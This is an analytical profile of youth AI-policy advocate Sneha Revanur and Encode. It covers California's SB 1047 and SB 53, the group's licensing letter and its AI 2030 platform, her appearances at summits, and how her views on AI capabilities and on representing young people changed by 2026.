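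The April committee's vote stood at 8 to 0 in favour of the bill when the clerk announced it, with the roll still open for absent members. The full Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The June committee's final vote was also 8 to 0, with three Republicans not voting, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), which takes its records from the legislature. One of them, Patterson, said he needed more time to hear from the people affected by the amendments. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 to 1 on 2 July.

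These results should not be credited to Revanur's testimony, because Democrats had large majorities in both chambers and some members voted yes while expecting the bill to change. Senator Dave Min, for instance, doubted that the state could recruit regulators with enough expertise and urged Wiener to consider a stripped-down version.

### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. CalChamber had made much the same criticism in April.

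Newsom then convened a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which became the core of SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to publish safety protocols. Encode co-sponsored this bill too, but had to give up the requirement for outside audits. The bill also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and some of its limits on releasing models.

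In 2026 Revanur argued that SB 1047 had made SB 53 possible, so its benefits had come later. She told Qureshi that the campaign for SB 1047 had built a coalition, accustomed legislators to regulating frontier AI and got Newsom's attention, which led to the expert group. Qureshi objected that SB 53 was much weaker and that attitudes had already shifted by then, as people grew more alarmed about newer models such as OpenAI's o3. Revanur called these "fair critiques" and agreed that SB 53 was not a victory against all odds.

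Both explanations are probably partly true. The expert group is the strongest evidence for Revanur's view, since Newsom set it up after vetoing SB 1047 and its recommendations ended up in SB 53. But it also means much of the law's content came from a source other than Encode. Her best example of direct influence is that SB 53 covers models that companies use internally without releasing them. She said industry wanted to remove this provision and Encode's negotiating was the main reason it survived, though this is her own account.

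Revanur also conceded that SB 1047 may have been too aggressive too soon, and that even the word "liability" had been politically toxic. She now prefers to start with something a few companies already do voluntarily and legally require it of all of them, which is close to what she told the Assembly committee in 2024. But such a law may not change much at first. She admitted that many companies were already producing safety plans before SB 53 required them, and said the greater benefit was that states were learning how to regulate AI.

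## What has she argued at summits and on panels, and how has her case changed?

Since the Harris meeting, Revanur has appeared at conferences in Davos and Paris, among other places. For several of these, the only record is a speaker's biography or the description of a trailer. The best evidence of her views is two documents that Encode published and a long interview she gave in May 2026. By then she had changed her mind about how capable AI would become, and partly about whom she could speak for.

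### The Futurist Summit and the "zero-sum" argument

Washington Post Live (2023), the newspaper's events arm, billed Revanur as a speaker at its Futurist Summit at the Post's offices in Washington on 26 October 2023. The other speakers included Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, Arati Prabhakar, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. The invitation doesn't give a subject for Revanur's session. But her group, Encode Justice, set out its position that month in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, its joint letter with the Future of Life Institute to Schumer and other members of Congress.

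The two groups wrote that AI governance "is not zero-sum", meaning that Congress could deal with present harms and catastrophic risk together. Their main example was a federal licensing system, similar to one that senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and narrower systems with high-risk uses. Independent evaluators would look for bias and manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was fair and safe and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. A new agency, modelled on the federal car safety regulator, would run the licensing.

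This is a good answer to the claim that a single law cannot cover both problems, but it doesn't show that the two never compete. Auditing a bail algorithm takes court records and people who understand them, while testing whether a model could help make a pathogen takes biologists. An agency with a limited budget would have to decide how many of each to hire, and legislators have limited time too.

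Many people who worked on present harms thought the conflict was real. TIME reported that some had complained of distraction when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, took their side. It cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that existential dangers would not be sudden and that people would have time to change course. That is a reason to deal with present harms first only if Brooks is right that there would be time.

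Others worried more about who would benefit. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" around the British government's AI safety summit that autumn. In the institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, she warned that if industry set the tone, regulation would entrench its interests. This is a serious objection to licensing in particular, because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Encode and the Future of Life Institute wrote that industry should not dominate the debate, but did not explain how their system would avoid protecting the largest developers.

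At the Futurist Summit, Whittaker called ChatGPT "a very expensive advertisement" and said that people were making predictions from it without understanding how useful such systems were, according to The Washington Post's *Transcript* (2023). Anyone who agreed with her would see little point in balancing the two concerns, because they would think one of them came from marketing. The joint letter's example of a jailbroken GPT-4 was some evidence against her view, but it only weakly supported the claim that AI might one day escape human control.

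Like Revanur, some of the people behind a May 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI rejected the split. In an essay for TIME, they called it a "false dichotomy" and argued that the two problems shared root causes.

### Davos and SXSW

In January 2024 Revanur spoke on an "Augmented People Panel" in Davos, Switzerland, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. Companies often hold their own events there that week, and this panel was probably one of them. The software company SAP hosts the trailer, *Augmented People Panel with Sneha Revanur* (2024), as part of a series called "The Art of Business", and the session does not appear to be listed in the Forum's programme. Revanur may also have attended the official meeting. Encode's biography calls her the youngest participant in that year's Forum, but the Forum itself does not seem to have confirmed this.

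SAP's description of the trailer names her and the panel but does not describe her argument. Her argument at the 2024 SXSW festival is not on record either, since the festival's speaker page has only her biography.

### AI 2030

Encode released its most detailed platform on 16 May 2024, the week before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety. Revanur, then 19, wrote it with four colleagues who were all 22. Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI 2030*, made 22 recommendations to governments and companies under five headings:

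- **Trust:** labels on AI-generated content and political advertising, clear signs when a user is dealing with a machine, and a right to opt out of embedded AI systems.
- **Rights:** public impact assessments and independent audits of systems that affect people's rights, and a way for those people to seek redress.
- **Work:** research money for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, a global retraining fund, and a willingness to consider a universal basic income.
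- **Weapons:** a treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control.
- **Safety:** a global authority to set standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and track large-scale computing hardware, plus an international research institute similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The group also wanted national governments to track the training of large models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable. These demands were similar to those in SB 1047, the California bill Revanur was supporting at the time. But 13 of the 22 recommendations came under trust and rights, so the platform was still mostly about existing harms.

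Some of the proposals were also much harder to achieve than others. A government could require labels on political advertising by passing an ordinary law, but a global authority with enforcement powers would need the agreement of the United States and China, among others. Revanur told the South China Morning Post that she was excited to see Chinese policymakers take the issue seriously, but that there were "some tension points" over values. Her co-author Luke Drago thought work on reducing catastrophic risks was "probably primed for international cooperation", according to the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*.

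The platform had over 300 signatories about a day after its launch, according to *AI 2030*, a supporter's post on an online forum. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for their warnings about advanced AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also signed, as did Maya Wiley, who had been at the Harris meeting. Their support is some evidence for Revanur's view that the two camps could work together, but it is fairly weak, because signing a long list takes little effort and does not commit anyone to an order of priority.

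The best-known political signatories had already left office or were about to. Mary Robinson was a former president of Ireland and Bill de Blasio a former mayor of New York. Audrey Tang's term as Taiwan's digital minister ended within days of the launch. Speaking to the South China Morning Post, Tang praised the group's "comprehensive approach".

Revanur had told The Washington Post that she wanted "young people and their concerns to be on the agenda" in Seoul. No government seems to have replied publicly to the platform. Some of its ideas were already common in AI policy, so even if a later law matched one of them, officials might not have taken the idea from Encode.

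### Paris and Normandy

Revanur spoke the following week at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. Her panel discussed whether AI could be safe, profitable and ethical at once, and the other speakers included Whittaker and Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German AI company Aleph Alpha. *Digesting AI from VivaTech 2024* (Albrecht, 2024), the organiser's summary, reports that Revanur thought AI had great potential but lacked proper regulation, and that she wanted more diverse voices, especially young ones, to shape it. She said the world was on the wrong path but that this was "entirely reversible", because it was "a matter of human decision-making".

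According to Albrecht, Revanur also echoed Whittaker's call for decentralisation. This is in tension with *AI 2030*. Whittaker wanted decentralised, open-source AI as an alternative to a few American companies, while Encode wanted a global authority to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no authority can reliably take it back. Revanur may have meant only that a handful of companies should not control AI, which is compatible with both positions, but Albrecht's summary is too short to tell.

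She was also listed as a speaker at a peace forum in Normandy, probably later in 2024. The forum's speaker page has her biography but no session or remarks, so her argument there is not on record.

Aspen Digital's speaker page lists Revanur as a 2026 speaker for Shared Futures, a New York forum on AI and culture. But the agenda in Aspen Digital's *Shared Futures* (2026) does not include her, so it is unclear whether she spoke.

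### From weak AI to strong AI

Revanur gave the fullest account of her views in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 26 and 28 May 2026, according to Encode's *80,000 Hours Podcast* (2026). She said that in 2020 she had expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, as some courts were doing, and people to overestimate these systems and defer to them even when they were biased or unreliable. She said she now worries more that society is "greatly underestimating and underpreparing for AI capabilities".

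Revanur changed her mind through using AI, not because of any particular argument. Friends who knew about her advocacy had tried to reason with her, without much success. After ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, using such systems every day made her feel "humbled" by how dismissive she had been. She decided she had been imagining the future in the wrong way, and that to avoid another surprise she would have to accept an "initially uncomfortable degree of extrapolation".

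Her account fits what she told Politico in spring 2023, when she said Encode was "pivoting" from its earlier scepticism. Using ChatGPT was a sensible reason to stop assuming that AI would remain weak, and AI's progress since then has supported her. But a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence of whether a much stronger system would resist human control or help someone build a weapon. She needs both the extrapolation and evidence from safety tests to support those fears.

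Her old and new fears are also more compatible than they seem. People can trust a system too much in a courtroom and also fail to prepare for what better systems will do elsewhere. More capable systems may even make overtrust worse, because people will have better reasons to hand over decisions and fewer chances to notice mistakes.

The change has led her to recommend that legislators and judges adopt AI faster, which would have been surprising in 2020. She fears that the executive branch will understand and use powerful AI long before Congress and the courts do, upsetting the balance between them. Encode began by campaigning to keep algorithms out of bail decisions. Helping a judge keep up with the executive is a different use of AI from scoring defendants, but the old worry about relying on faulty software applies to both, and she did not discuss it in this context.

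Present harms are still part of her case. She told Qureshi that Encode looks for political candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously and also have ambitious plans on job losses and child safety, a combination she said has been "hard to find so far". Her remark suggests that politicians still tend to choose one concern over the other, though it does not refute her 2023 argument, which was about what good policy could do.

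### Speaking for a generation

Revanur's earlier appeals relied heavily on her age. In the 2023 joint letter, Encode described itself as a movement of nearly 900 young people that "represents a generation". In *AI 2030*, it reported having 1,000 members and claimed to represent "millions of young people across the globe". She told the South China Morning Post that world leaders had "a particular duty" to her generation because it would inherit the effects of AI.

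By 2026 Revanur thought it almost impossible for anyone to be the voice of the people on AI, and said it "just wasn't true" that Encode had been that voice under its earlier set-up. She also had a practical reason for moving away from high school and college volunteers. Encode could get many of them to call their members of Congress, but it struggled to turn their unpaid work into political results.

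Encode now brings together allies who already have firm views, including socially conservative family groups, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and singers and actors who don't want software to copy their voices. They have worked together against attempts in Congress to block or override state AI laws, known as federal preemption. Revanur said she would rather let such people tell their own stories than claim to be their ambassador.

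Qureshi objected that a coalition this broad might agree only on the lowest common denominator. Revanur called this "a fair concern" and admitted that it is easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. Encode tries to limit the problem by deciding in advance what it won't support. When a partner asks it to back a child-safety bill, for example, Nathan Calvin checks how the bill would affect free speech. Revanur also said that allies who trust Encode are more willing to discuss objections to a bill's wording.

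Coalitions still have a problem of representation. A bereaved mother can speak with authority about what happened to her child, but other parents may want different laws. Encode also helps decide which groups to bring together, which affects whose stories legislators hear. The new approach is more honest than claiming to represent millions of people who never chose Encode, but it leaves out anyone without an organised group.

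Her earlier and later positions are partly compatible. She can still say that young people will live with AI for longer, because that is a claim about their interests and can be true even if they disagree about what to do. Her 2026 view makes it hard to defend the claim that Encode represents them, which requires some evidence of what they want or some way for them to choose Encode. She can still make her 2023 argument for "the credential of lived experience", which fits the coalition approach quite well.

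Even the first claim supports less than Encode sometimes suggested. The group wrote in *AI 2030* that young people had the most to gain from AI as well as the most to lose, so their longer future does not by itself favour stricter rules. Revanur now thinks AI could require much more aggressive measures within a year or two. If the danger is that close, older people have nearly as much reason to worry as she does.
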